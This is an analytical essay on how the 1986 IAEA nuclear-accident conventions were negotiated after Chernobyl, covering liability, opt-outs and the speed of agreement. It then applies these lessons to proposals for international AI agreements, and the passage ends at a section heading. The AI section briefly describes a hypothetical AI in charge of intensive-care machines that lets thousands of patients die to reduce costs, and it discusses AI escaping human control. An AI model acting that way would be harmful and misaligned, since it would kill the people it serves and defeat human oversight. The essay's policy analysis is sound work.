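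Article 8 is more specific about immunities than the guidelines were. Foreign personnel cannot face arrest, prosecution or civil suits in the requesting state for what they do in performing their duties. This immunity covers only people the requesting state has accepted in advance, and the state need not extend it to its own nationals or permanent residents. Foreign personnel must also respect local law and stay out of domestic affairs.

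The changes on liability were the most important. The drafters added an exception for deliberate harm, which the guidelines did not have. They also required the requesting state to compensate the helper for deaths and injuries among its personnel and for lost or damaged equipment, other than consumable supplies.

In Article 10 of the treaty, the drafters also dropped the guidelines' provision that a helper should not be liable for damage "caused by the nuclear accident" itself. Read literally, this provision would have protected a country that contaminated its neighbour and then sent a team to help clean up. It may have meant little in practice, because another paragraph preserved liability under existing conventions and national law.

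### The objections of Argentina and Luxembourg

States that expected to send help wanted protection from claims. In August 1986 the American expert said it would "facilitate offers of assistance" from the United States if parties accepted all of Articles 8 and 10. He added that his government would ask for reimbursement but would consider waiving it.

According to the IAEA record, Argentina's expert replied that the draft mainly protected the state providing assistance. He described it as a "service contract" governed by the laws of general commerce, and did not think governments should turn such a contract into international law. He accepted that helpers might be entitled to some guarantees for their personnel, but called the immunities in Article 8 "quite unrealistic" in an emergency.

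His strongest objection was to Article 10, which he said disregarded important ethical principles. The helper would take no responsibility for any damage it caused. The stricken state would bear the damage from the accident and also have to pay for whatever the helper lost.

He exaggerated slightly, because the article does not protect a helper in cases of wilful misconduct, but his description was otherwise accurate. Whether the arrangement is unfair depends on where the accident began. If a country's own reactor has failed and it asks foreigners to work in dangerous conditions, it is reasonable for that country to carry the risk of their mistakes. But the treaty also applies when the country asking for help did nothing to cause the accident, and the case for making it carry that risk is then much weaker.

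Luxembourg's expert concentrated on the possibility that a state which had caused an accident could help one of its victims and then demand reimbursement. He found this unacceptable and thought that whoever was responsible for the contamination should pay for both the damage and the assistance.

For example, if a plant across the border contaminated Luxembourg, the neighbouring government could send crews to clean the streets and bill Luxembourg for their wages. Under Article 10, Luxembourg would also have to pay for any equipment the crews lost. The neighbour would have to consider where the accident began when deciding whether to charge, but it could still charge. Luxembourg could refuse help on those terms, though it might need the help too much to do so.

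### Opt-out declarations

The drafters let any state declare, when it signed or joined, that certain provisions would not bind it, rather than rewrite the terms to satisfy these critics.

Under Article 8(9), a state can reject all or part of the detailed rules on immunities and taxes. It must still grant the privileges helpers need to do their work, because the general duty in Article 8(1) has no opt-out. Article 10(5) lets a state reject all or part of the rules on claims, or accept them except in cases of gross negligence. Article 13(3) lets it opt out of compulsory dispute settlement, under which either side could take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year.

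The opt-outs were enough for some doubters. Malaysia's expert had difficulties with the immunities, which his country's laws would normally govern, but noted that states could exempt themselves. When Malaysia joined in September 1987, it accepted the immunities and opted out only of dispute settlement. Argentina joined in January 1990 and used all three opt-outs in full, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

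The option to opt out did not help Luxembourg, because the treaty does not allow it for Article 7, which covers costs. Luxembourg stayed out until 26 September 2000, exactly fourteen years after the treaty's adoption, and then joined without any declaration.

GAO's report on the response to Chernobyl counted four early opt-outs on immunities (France, Ireland, Norway and Turkey) and four on claims (China, France, Ireland and the Netherlands). The declarations in the United Nations treaty record varied much more than these counts show. France and Ireland rejected both sets of rules completely. Norway refused foreign helpers immunity from civil suits and exemption from tax, but kept their immunity from prosecution. China rejected the rules on claims only in cases of gross negligence, and the Netherlands excluded them only while it was applying the treaty provisionally. Turkey had said only that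 it might make a declaration when it ratified.

Many other states used the opt-outs later. At least thirteen have rejected the main rules on claims outright, including Canada, India, Iran and Israel. Austria, Finland, Italy and Denmark opted out only in cases of gross negligence. Australia, which had pressed for the treaty from the start, rejected the detailed immunities. Some declarations were specific. Japan limited the exemption from its income tax, and Eritrea excluded traffic violations and car accidents.

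Several Soviet-bloc governments used the third opt-out. Hungary explained in its declaration that a court or tribunal could have jurisdiction only if all the parties had voluntarily accepted it beforehand. Without Article 13(3), these governments might have refused to join.

### The American answer

A state that opts out of the rules on claims does not have to protect foreign helpers from claims, but its own teams can still expect that protection when they go abroad. The drafters dealt with this imbalance in dispute settlement, where a state that opts out of a procedure cannot use it against others. They did not write a similar rule into Articles 8 and 10.

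The United States tried to fill this gap with a declaration. According to GAO, the United States reserved a reciprocal right to suspend the provisions on immunities and claims in a dispute with a state that had opted out of them. For example, if Irish specialists helped after an American accident, the United States could deny them the protection that Ireland denied to Americans. International law usually makes reservations reciprocal anyway, so the declaration may only have removed any doubt.

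The United States expected to send help more often than receive it, so threatening reciprocity gave it little leverage. It had more under Article 2, because it could set its terms before agreeing to send anyone. For example, it could ask a state that had rejected Article 10 to promise in writing to cover all claims.

The opt-outs brought more states into the treaty. Their main drawback is that where a state has used them, governments may again have to negotiate liability during the emergency, which the American proposal of 1981 was meant to prevent.

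### An example

Suppose a foreign crew is clearing contaminated rubble at the host government's request. Its excavator hits a privately owned warehouse, wrecking a wall and the excavator's arm.

Under the default rules, the warehouse owner cannot sue the crew members in the host country's courts. If the owner claims against the sending state or its contractor, the host government must handle the claim and pay any award. It must also compensate the sender for the excavator. If the excavator had hit a government building instead, the host would have had to bear the loss, because it has promised not to sue.

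The treaty makes the host government responsible for handling the owner's claim but does not guarantee that the owner will receive anything. National law would presumably decide whether the claim succeeds.

If the host had opted out of all of Article 10(2), it would owe the sender nothing under the treaty for the excavator and would not have to take over the owner's claim. National law or a separate agreement would determine who paid. The crew would still have personal immunity unless the host had also opted out of that part of Article 8. Under Norway's declaration at signature, by contrast, the owner could sue the crew in a Norwegian court, but Norway would have to cover the cost.

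Article 10(2) ends with an exception for wilful misconduct, which is most naturally read as applying to the whole paragraph. If the driver rammed the warehouse on purpose, the host could therefore sue the sender and would not have to take over the owner's claim or pay for the excavator.

| Case | Owner's claim for the warehouse | Sender's loss on the excavator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake, default rules | Host deals with it and covers any award | Host pays |
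| Gross negligence, default rules | Host deals with it and covers any award | Host pays |
| Gross negligence, host has opted out for such cases | National law or another agreement decides | Host owes nothing under the treaty |
| Host has opted out completely | National law or another agreement decides | Host owes nothing under the treaty |
| Wilful misconduct | National law or another agreement decides | Host owes nothing under the treaty |

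The driver's own position is less clear, because Article 8 has no exception for misconduct. GAO describes one, but seems to have taken it from Article 10. A court could still find that deliberate destruction was not part of the driver's duties and so fell outside the immunity. When Denmark ratified in 2008, it removed the doubt for accidents on its territory by refusing immunity from legal process in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

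### Why nobody has to help

The treaty follows the guidelines and makes every stage of assistance voluntary. A state can refuse a request, and it is not required to ask for help or accept an offer. The American expert stressed that each party had the right to decide "whether to request, offer or receive such assistance".

Governments had good reasons to want this freedom. A country might need its own specialists, particularly if the radioactive cloud was heading towards it. A country with a damaged reactor might not want foreigners inside the plant. The right to refuse them also addressed much of the earlier complaint that a convention would intrude on domestic matters.

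The US Department of Energy was equally concerned about money. It told GAO that nothing in the treaty should imply that the IAEA or its members had to provide free aid.

The disadvantage is that a party could ask every other party for help and receive none. The duty to reply still has some value, since a party that gets a quick refusal can ask another.

### No new money for the IAEA

The drafters gave the agency many tasks, including passing on requests, coordinating help, training emergency staff and keeping a register of available experts, but no budget for them. Under Article 2(6), the agency provides "appropriate resources allocated for this purpose", so how much it can offer depends on what its members have set aside.

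According to the IAEA record, Brazil's expert was pleased that the two treaties had no financial implications and so did not worry his government. Belgium's expert said the agency should not need additional resources to apply them, and the American expert was glad that neither treaty would in itself require any.

The drafters left the budget alone in August, which avoided a funding dispute that could have divided the members. GAO reports that some countries without nuclear power feared new safety programmes would take money from technical cooperation, while the nuclear-weapon states and some others worried about the budget for safeguards inspections.

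Sweden's expert warned that the agency would have more work and would need strong support from its members. Egypt's expert pointed out that the states were only asking the agency to perform the tasks in Article 5, and that the agency's governing bodies would have to decide how to respond. In April 1987, two months after the treaty took effect, the IAEA's emergency response unit had three people, and officials still had no detailed information on how the agency would carry out the treaties or what funds it would have.

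### The question left for later

The largest omission was the liability of the state where an accident began. Luxembourg's expert called responsibility the "fundamental question". Austria's expert also regretted the omission, because governments were ultimately responsible for their people's health, safety and property.

The experts could not agree on even a general statement about responsibility. West Germany wanted the preambles to mention every state's responsibility to ensure that nuclear activities were carried out in a way that protected the public and the environment, but it accepted the texts without this when the other experts disagreed.

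Postponing the question of liability to victims abroad made agreement easier, but it left people in other countries harmed by Chernobyl's fallout with no new way to claim compensation. Austria's expert called the question particularly urgent and asked governments to take it up as soon as possible after adopting the two treaties, with the IAEA in a leading role.

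## Shock, preparation or modest content: why it went so fast

Governments put off the question of liability to victims abroad, avoiding a dispute that could have delayed the 1986 treaties for years. Some participants and later scholars have suggested that the treaties went through quickly because they required so little of governments. Others credit the shock of Chernobyl, or the drafts and guidelines that the IAEA already had. Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, calls such a quick result among 62 states "extremely rare" in the history of international law.

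### Shock

The simplest evidence for shock is that the quick action of 1986 "sharply contrasts", as GAO wrote, with the failed American efforts of 1981 to 1984. Both efforts went through the IAEA and faced most of the same legal problems, but GAO says the accident changed many governments' view that a convention would intrude on national matters.

Several drafters gave similar accounts. According to the IAEA record, the American expert recalled his country's 1981 proposal and said that governments had not been ready for such treaties until the previous few months. He had an interest in saying so, since it made the earlier failure look like bad timing rather than a bad proposal. But Czechoslovakia's expert also said that political will had made it possible to solve problems that had once seemed insurmountable.

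Much of the pressure came through public opinion. Italy's expert warned that his government would struggle to keep developing nuclear power without public support. When the United States accepted Article 3, which covers accidents with nuclear weapons and other accidents outside the main duty, its expert said that recognizing such accidents in some way might reassure world opinion. The American remark is some of the best evidence for the shock explanation because it connects the public reaction to a concession on a particular clause.

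The shock also cut out most of the waiting between meetings that had slowed the work on the guidelines.

But shock doesn't explain why governments agreed on these two subjects. Chernobyl gave them at least as good a reason to regulate reactors as to report accidents, yet they declined to write binding reactor rules.

### Preparation

Australia's expert praised the Secretariat's drafts with good reason. The experts had working texts from the first day, and much of the thinking behind those texts was older. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, Pelzer traces the agency's discussions of emergency assistance back to 1958, so government lawyers in 1986 had nearly three decades of work to draw on.

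Pelzer describes A. O. Adede's 1987 book on the negotiation, *The IAEA Notification and Assistance Conventions in Case of Nuclear Accidents*, as an exact article-by-article history. Its subtitle calls the treaties a landmark in the "treaty making process", which emphasizes how governments made them rather than how much they required.

The two treaties offer a partial test of this explanation, because the same meeting produced both in the same four weeks. The assistance treaty was better prepared and caused less trouble, while the experts argued over the scope of the notification treaty until the last day. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because governments would have disagreed about nuclear weapons however good the draft was.

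Preparation alone had achieved little before 1986. A good draft can shorten a negotiation, but governments must first want to negotiate. According to the same volume, the agency worked on a multilateral assistance agreement in the mid-1960s but eventually concluded that it was unattainable. The 1984 guidelines existed for more than two years without leading to a treaty.

### Modest content

Austria's expert told the August meeting that the compromise was "at a comparatively low level", according to the IAEA record. Sweden's expert welcomed both treaties but called their terms rather general. Turkey's expert said most delegations had come to Vienna expecting more comprehensive texts.

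Scholars have reached similar conclusions. Cameron (1988), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, called the treaties a considerable achievement but thought they showed how determined governments were to keep control of nuclear matters at home. Pelzer wrote that the notification treaty created obligations "for the willing only", who would probably have reported an accident anyway. He also suggested that the more states take part in a negotiation, the vaguer and less binding the result is likely to be.

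The history of one clause in the Assistance Convention supports this view. The Secretariat's draft said that a state receiving a request for help "shall use its best endeavours" to provide it promptly, within the limits of its capability. On the opening day, Blix told the experts that this was a real obligation, "but it does not go very far". The experts still removed it, leaving only the duty to decide on the request and reply.

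Some of the treaties' terms were stronger, such as the coverage of military reactors. Modest content alone also can't explain the timing, because other governments turned down the similarly limited American proposal of 1981 but accepted a treaty on the same subject five years later.

### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, offered a way to combine these explanations in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He had interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to find out why the government suddenly took up some ideas after ignoring them for years.

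Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. In the first, officials come to see some condition as a problem that needs action, often after a disaster. In the second, specialists develop and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. In the third, the political situation shifts as governments and the public mood change. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives the advocates of a proposal a chance to push it forward. The window usually closes soon, and a proposal that isn't ready may miss it. Kingdon also found that a proposal survives among specialists only if it looks workable and the people who must approve it could plausibly accept it.

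For nuclear accidents, the theory predicts no treaty before 1986, because the United States had a proposal but too few governments saw an urgent need for it. It predicts quick agreement after Chernobyl on whatever was both ready and acceptable, and notification and assistance met both conditions fairly well. The theory also predicts that a proposal rejected by important governments would fail even at the height of public alarm.

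Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, reached a similar view of arms control from 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts and a review of ten treaties. He found that most arms control treaties rest on years or decades of earlier work, which governments act on when political circumstances are favourable and they feel some urgency. But he chose the ten treaties partly because many states had joined and complied with them, so his study tells us more about how successful treaties came about than about how often well-prepared proposals fail even after a crisis.

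Kingdon's theory also has a weakness, because one can always judge afterwards whether the political will existed by whether the treaty succeeded. A fair test needs evidence of what governments wanted before the result was known.

In May 1986, according to GAO, the Group of Seven leaders called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents and also declared that each country with nuclear power was fully responsible for the safety of its own plants. From that statement, a reader at the time could have predicted that states would accept a notification treaty more readily than binding international rules for reactors.

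### The safety standards that governments refused

Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards for nuclear plants anyway, with inspections to check that countries followed them. According to GAO, they argued that this would reduce the risk of an accident and make information about national safety requirements more widely available.

Austria and West Germany suggested two existing programmes as models. One was the agency's safeguards system, in which inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. States that accept safeguards are legally required to admit the inspectors. The other was the Operational Safety Review Team programme, in which experienced specialists spend about three weeks at a plant advising its managers. These teams came only by invitation, and the host government could keep their report confidential.

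The IAEA already had much of the technical material in the about 60 codes and guides it had written on topics such as the siting, design and operation of nuclear plants. But nobody had turned these into a treaty, and GAO found no specific plan for binding standards or inspections. Blix thought it might be feasible to make some of the standards binding as minimum rules.

The United States and many other members objected on grounds of sovereignty, cost and usefulness. The American ambassador to the agency called safety standards and inspections "jealously guarded national prerogatives". American officials also feared that an agreed minimum would be no stricter than the least demanding country's standards. The inspectors would also have had to understand several different designs among the 396 reactors running in the 26 countries with nuclear power.

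The two sides also disagreed about money. The agency spent $38 million on safeguards in 1986, and the State Department expected safety inspections to cost even more. IAEA officials had made no estimate, but believed inspections would cost a small fraction of what countries spent building and running the reactors. The officials were probably right, but the comparison would not have persuaded a finance ministry that was holding the agency's budget flat.

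In November 1986 more than 170 experts from 48 countries met to consider, among other things, whether some standards could become binding. GAO reports in one place that the group proposed turning some standards into minimum binding rules or guidelines, but in another that the group considered mandatory rules unnecessary. The second account fits better with what governments then did. They kept the standards voluntary and funded more review missions, nine for 1987 and seventeen for 1988.

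This is the most useful comparison with the two treaties, because it involved the same accident, the same agency and many of the same governments. The shock was as strong as it would ever be, and the technical groundwork was extensive. The proposal lacked the consent of countries that would have had to let outsiders judge their reactors. It also lacked a draft treaty, but the objections were to the idea itself, so a draft would probably not have saved it.

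### Other accidents and other treaties

The Three Mile Island accident on 28 March 1979 frightened the public but caused no significant contamination abroad. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, the IAEA had until then played only a minor part in emergency planning. In June its Board added mutual emergency assistance to the safety programme. The accident therefore started the preparation but put too little pressure on other governments to produce a treaty. The volume quotes a resolution proposed by the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States under which government representatives would "prepare an international convention". The Board settled for a study in 1982, and the process produced only guidelines.

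The Joint Protocol of 1988 linked two treaties on compensation for nuclear damage. Each treaty covered a different group of states, and victims in one group could not generally claim under the other group's treaty. Between 1972 and 1975, officials did much of the groundwork for a link, but governments left it unfinished for about a decade. The IAEA took the subject up again in 1984 and 1985, before Chernobyl. The accident then helped to speed up the work, according to O. von Busekist's chapter in the same volume, and governments adopted the protocol in September 1988. The preparation and the limited aim came before the shock, which helped to complete the work. Governments still needed about two years after the accident, although the protocol dealt with a narrower problem than either of the 1986 treaties.

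Governments accepted binding obligations on the safety of power plants in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, eight years after Chernobyl. In February 1992 the Board set up a group to prepare the convention, and about 100 experts from 45 countries took part. They had an agreed technical text to work from, the agency's *Safety Fundamentals*, but still needed seven meetings over two years. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, the group's secretary, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume that the main dispute was over how detailed and broad the treaty should be. Some countries, mainly European ones with few or no nuclear plants, wanted a detailed treaty covering the whole fuel cycle, and some of them wanted mandatory controls by the agency. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted general principles for power plants only, and they largely prevailed.

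The resulting convention has no international inspections. Each party reports on its own safety measures, and the other parties review the report at meetings held at least every three years. So the preparation was good and the content fairly modest, but there was no recent disaster pushing governments to act quickly. Pelzer credits Chernobyl with making them willing to discuss such a treaty, which suggests that a shock can still have effects long afterwards. The convention entered into force in October 1996, more than two years after its adoption. It needed 22 states to join, including 17 with nuclear reactors, whereas each of the 1986 treaties had needed only any three states.

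The accident at Japan's Fukushima plant began on 11 March 2011. Six months later the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Russia had proposed amendments to both the Early Notification Convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but the plan only asked the parties to consider such proposals. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required new plants to be designed to avoid releases causing long-term contamination. Improvements at existing plants would have had the same aim.

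A conference in February 2015 failed to agree on the Swiss text and instead adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* describes the lasting changes after Fukushima as better peer review and practical arrangements under the existing treaties. Governments had a shock and a short, clear proposal, but several important ones did not want to be legally bound by it. The proposal also came nearly three years after the accident, when the pressure had weakened. Governments could also promise to apply existing treaties better, which they could not do in 1986.

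**The Pandemic Agreement after COVID-19.** The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its members set up a negotiating body in December 2021 and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. They adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. That was more than five years after the declaration, and they had still put off the hardest part.

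That part is an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. Countries would share these quickly and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments others developed from them. Governments had hoped to approve the annex in May 2026 but did not finish it. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to heads of government to help complete it.

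Progress since then has been slow. Writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) that a week of talks in September had ended without consensus. The open points included which pathogens the annex would cover and what countries would have to do when they detected one. A few delegations said there was agreement that countries had no reason to rush, given the stakes. That same month, one of the agreement's architects warned about delay in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

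In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, an experienced diplomat and France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On 13 November, member states repeated their commitment to have the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). States cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex.

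COVID-19 was a far greater shock than Chernobyl. WHO's members also had some preparation, since they already had binding rules on reporting outbreaks. But they had not agreed on terms for access to medicines, an issue that involves a great deal of money and divides richer countries from poorer ones. In 1986 governments faced a comparable problem over liability, but they left it out of the treaties rather than wait to resolve it. The pandemic negotiators also postponed their hardest question, but they made the whole agreement depend on resolving it.

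### What the cases cannot separate

The table gives a rough judgement of each case. Some entries are debatable, especially those on how acceptable a proposal was, because the clearest evidence that governments could accept a proposal is often that they accepted it.

| Proposal | Recent shock | Prepared terms | Acceptable to the main states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance treaty, 1981 | Moderate | Few at first | Terms yes, treaty no | Guidelines in 1984 |
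| Notification and assistance treaties, 1986 | Strong | Yes | Yes, after compromises | Adopted four months after the Board's decision |
| Binding safety standards, 1986 | Strong | Technical standards, but no treaty draft | No | Standards stayed voluntary |
| Joint Protocol, 1988 | Strong | Yes | Yes | Adopted after about two years |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Fading | Yes | Yes, without inspections | Adopted after more than two years |
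| Amendments after Fukushima | Strong, then fading | Yes | No | Non-binding declaration in 2015 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Very strong | Partly | Only without the annex | Adopted in 2025, not yet open for signature |

The pattern fits Kingdon's theory reasonably well. A strong shock did not produce binding rules when important governments opposed them. Governments also agreed treaties without a fresh disaster, but these took years. The 1986 treaties had all three advantages and were by far the fastest. But the Joint Protocol seems to have had the same three and took far longer. The theory is therefore better for predicting whether governments will agree than how quickly.

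It is harder to say how much each factor contributed in 1986, partly because the factors affected one another. The hurry to finish before September probably made the treaties more modest. Experts who had only four weeks could not define every term or settle who should pay the victims of an accident. The modest content may therefore have resulted from the speed as well as contributed to it.

Preparation and modest content overlap too. The experts who wrote the guidelines had already avoided much of what governments would refuse, so the prepared terms were also relatively acceptable. Separating the two effects would require a case where an ambitious proposal already had a complete draft treaty when a disaster struck. The 1986 proposal for binding standards comes closest, but it had no such draft.

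The cases also differ in other ways that could matter. The Convention on Nuclear Safety dealt with how countries run their own plants, a more sensitive subject than warning other countries of an accident. The pandemic talks involve nearly every country in the world and a large industry. In 1986 both superpowers wanted an agreement, and each had a nuclear programme to defend. The two treaties of that year should count as one success, since they came from the same meeting.

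The way people choose such cases is also a problem. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, Jankowitsch-Prevor lists other disasters that led to new law, including the Torrey Canyon oil spill and the chemical accident at Seveso in Italy. This list shows that disasters can lead to treaties, but to find out how often they do, one would also have to count the disasters after which governments agreed on nothing, which are much easier to forget.

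We lack the most useful comparison, a disaster after which governments wanted a modest treaty but had no text to start from. It would show how much the IAEA's preparation mattered. The assistance guidelines took only brief meetings to prepare, which hints that without that earlier work, the drafters of 1986 might have needed several more weeks, or somewhat longer because they were writing binding law, but probably not several more years.

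## Should AI agreements be prepared for a crisis or reached before one?

The 1984 assistance guidelines ended up serving as a treaty text ready for the next disaster, though they were not written for that purpose. Some people now propose deliberately preparing AI agreements in the same way. Others think that the first serious AI disaster could be too late, or that anything governments agree on in its aftermath will be poor. The comparison with Chernobyl is also disputed.

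### Preparing texts for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding rules on the most advanced AI are close to impossible for now. In its account, the United States has no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, China cannot let outsiders inspect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and many other countries want access to the technology more than they want strict rules. A crisis could briefly change this by making inaction worse than cooperation and weakening those who would normally block a deal.

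The paper therefore proposes that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Countries would settle the scope and main duties in advance, outline enforcement, and write the text in modules so they could use whichever parts fitted the crisis. They would also agree on "red lines", risks that nobody should accept, and give the public institutes that test AI models a formal role in emergencies. The paper's example of a ready text is an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, which existed years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty in 2016.

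Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, also expects a disaster to change minds. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he predicted an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, probably an attack on an energy system that would cause a massive power failure. He thought the world could recover and that most leaders would take notice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell explained in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that the other case was that governments never stepped in.

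Wilkinson and colleagues draw most of their lessons from the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017. They give Chernobyl only a few sentences, one of which credits it with producing conventions "that Cold War tensions had previously blocked". GAO's account of the years before 1986 does not support this, since it attributes none of the objections to Moscow. Cold War rivalry does not seem to have been the main obstacle, so Chernobyl gives less reason to expect that a shock would overcome the rivalry between the United States and China on AI.

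Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude that crises are most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm falls equally on all the major powers and nobody can shift the blame to one country. Chernobyl met neither condition. The fallout did far more damage in the Soviet Union and Europe than in the United States, and everyone knew the reactor was Soviet. The clear blame may even have helped, since it gave the Soviet Union a reason to repair its reputation.

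Their plan asks governments to agree on the main duties of a treaty, which Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge those governments cannot do at present. They answer that officials can work on a draft without committing their countries to it, and can leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later. The 1982 study group is a good precedent, because its experts accepted terms that their governments were unwilling to make law. But those terms mostly concerned visiting engineers. American and Chinese officials would find it much harder to draft rules for inspecting each other's AI companies, even on paper.

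### Would people know what had happened?

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that the cause of an AI disaster would be obvious. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she imagines an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines that lets several thousand patients die because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. News would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a bereaved family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have lost interest or would refuse to believe it.

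Elmore thinks people treat a disaster as a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean and what to do next, so she wants to persuade them beforehand. A reader replied that campaigners should also keep policy proposals ready and build relationships for moments when officials are paying attention. She agreed, so her practical advice differs fairly little from Chatham House's. She objects mainly to people hoping that a disaster will make persuasion unnecessary.

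The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research group, has published a framework for monitoring the loss of human control over AI. According to IST's *Q&A* (2026), the framework is meant to help experts track warning signs and explain them to policymakers before it is too late. It could make an incident easier to identify, but it would not settle how serious an incident has to be before governments act. In September a headline in the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje (2026) quoted Hinton as saying "this is a small Chernobyl", and by November he was predicting a full-sized one. Governments that wait for an event everyone recognises as AI's Chernobyl could dismiss a series of smaller incidents.

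In 1986 this problem hardly arose, because Moscow admitted the damage to its reactor on the day Sweden raised the alarm.

### Agreement before the first disaster

The case for reaching AI agreements before a crisis is that the world might not recover from one. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, says that if anyone uses present methods to build an AI that surpasses humans, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". The AI researcher David Krueger writes in *Warning Shots* that a single incident could kill everyone and that nobody can count on a smaller one happening first.

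Others reach a similar conclusion from less extreme premises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligent AI would not necessarily make negotiations much faster. Governments may therefore have to start negotiating long before the danger arrives. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a survivable disaster that would make agreement harder. If someone used AI to create a severe pandemic, governments would be busy managing it while AI companies continued at nearly the same pace.

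Several public appeals call for agreements to be reached before a crisis. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts backed in September 2025, asks governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. A former British defence secretary argued for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. On 2 December 2026, less than a month before the red-lines deadline, Fauchet (2026) was still calling for a global agreement in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, and wanted the leading companies to agree on limits first.

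Governments may not act without a disaster, but Krueger gives several reasons to doubt this. Public concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and job losses could create pressure for limits even if no AI system escapes control. Fauchet cites a June Pew survey in which 71 percent of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs. Most importantly, Krueger expects politicians to take the threat as seriously as a possible war once they realise that their own lives are at risk. With other disasters, they could usually delay action without endangering themselves.

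One reader of *Warning Shots* disagreed, arguing that most people change their minds about such things only after something visceral happens. But the reader thought a vivid fictional scenario could have this effect, so no one would have to die.

What happened before 1986 supports the sceptics. Most governments that answered the IAEA's 1982 questionnaire knew they might need foreign help, yet the agency's members settled for guidelines. Krueger could fairly answer that a reactor accident did not threaten ministers personally. His own example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments quickly understood. After the Second World War, he writes, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed on the details. They never disarmed, which suggests that governments can understand a danger early and still fail to agree on what to do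 about it.

None of this makes waiting safe. If MIRI is right about the danger, the poor prospects of an early agreement are bad news. But MIRI's view of the danger is disputed. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writing on AI safety often assumed things would go from fine to lost almost at once, and that this now looks less likely because AI abilities have developed unevenly. It recommends preparing for warnings that are survivable but ambiguous.

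### What the draft treaties would require

Some campaigners have already written treaty texts. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a report of more than fifty pages by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe AI applications.

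*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts such duties into legal language. Each party would have to prevent the development of superintelligence on its territory. It would also have to stop any work that "materially" advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would be the last. The table compares these duties with those of the Early Notification Convention.

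| | Early Notification Convention | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Report certain accidents | Prevent the development of superintelligence, and work leading towards it |
| When it applies | Once an accident has happened | All the time |
| States outside the treaty | Warn them if a release may affect them | Help other parties' reasonable efforts to stop them, or at least not obstruct those efforts |
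| Equipment | No limits | Only parties may own or run certain AI chips and chip factories |
| Checks on compliance | No inspections | Verification arrangements |

The draft treaty would require far more of governments than a duty to notify does. A government can meet a duty to notify with a telephone call and some data, and it can keep running its reactors as before. Under the draft treaty, it would have to halt some of the most valuable research in its economy and let others verify the halt. Even the binding safety standards that governments refused in 1986 would have been less demanding, because countries could have kept building nuclear plants.

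An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would limit how much computing power anyone may use for AI. Its preamble would allow human-level AI only once the international community was confident of controlling it.

The MIRI drafters know that the main parties to their proposed agreement distrust each other. A summary listed under Abecassis, a co-author of the report, compares the proposal to a defensive military coalition and cites cases where former enemies joined forces against an urgent common threat. Members of such coalitions usually agree on what the threat is, but the United States and China do not yet agree that superintelligence is a threat.

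These drafts also differ from the 1984 assistance guidelines, which government experts wrote. A text from a campaigning research institute can still save time by showing what a treaty must cover, but it gives little indication of what governments would accept. Chatham House's proposal is closer to the IAEA's experience in this respect because it would have states do the drafting.

### Rules made in a hurry

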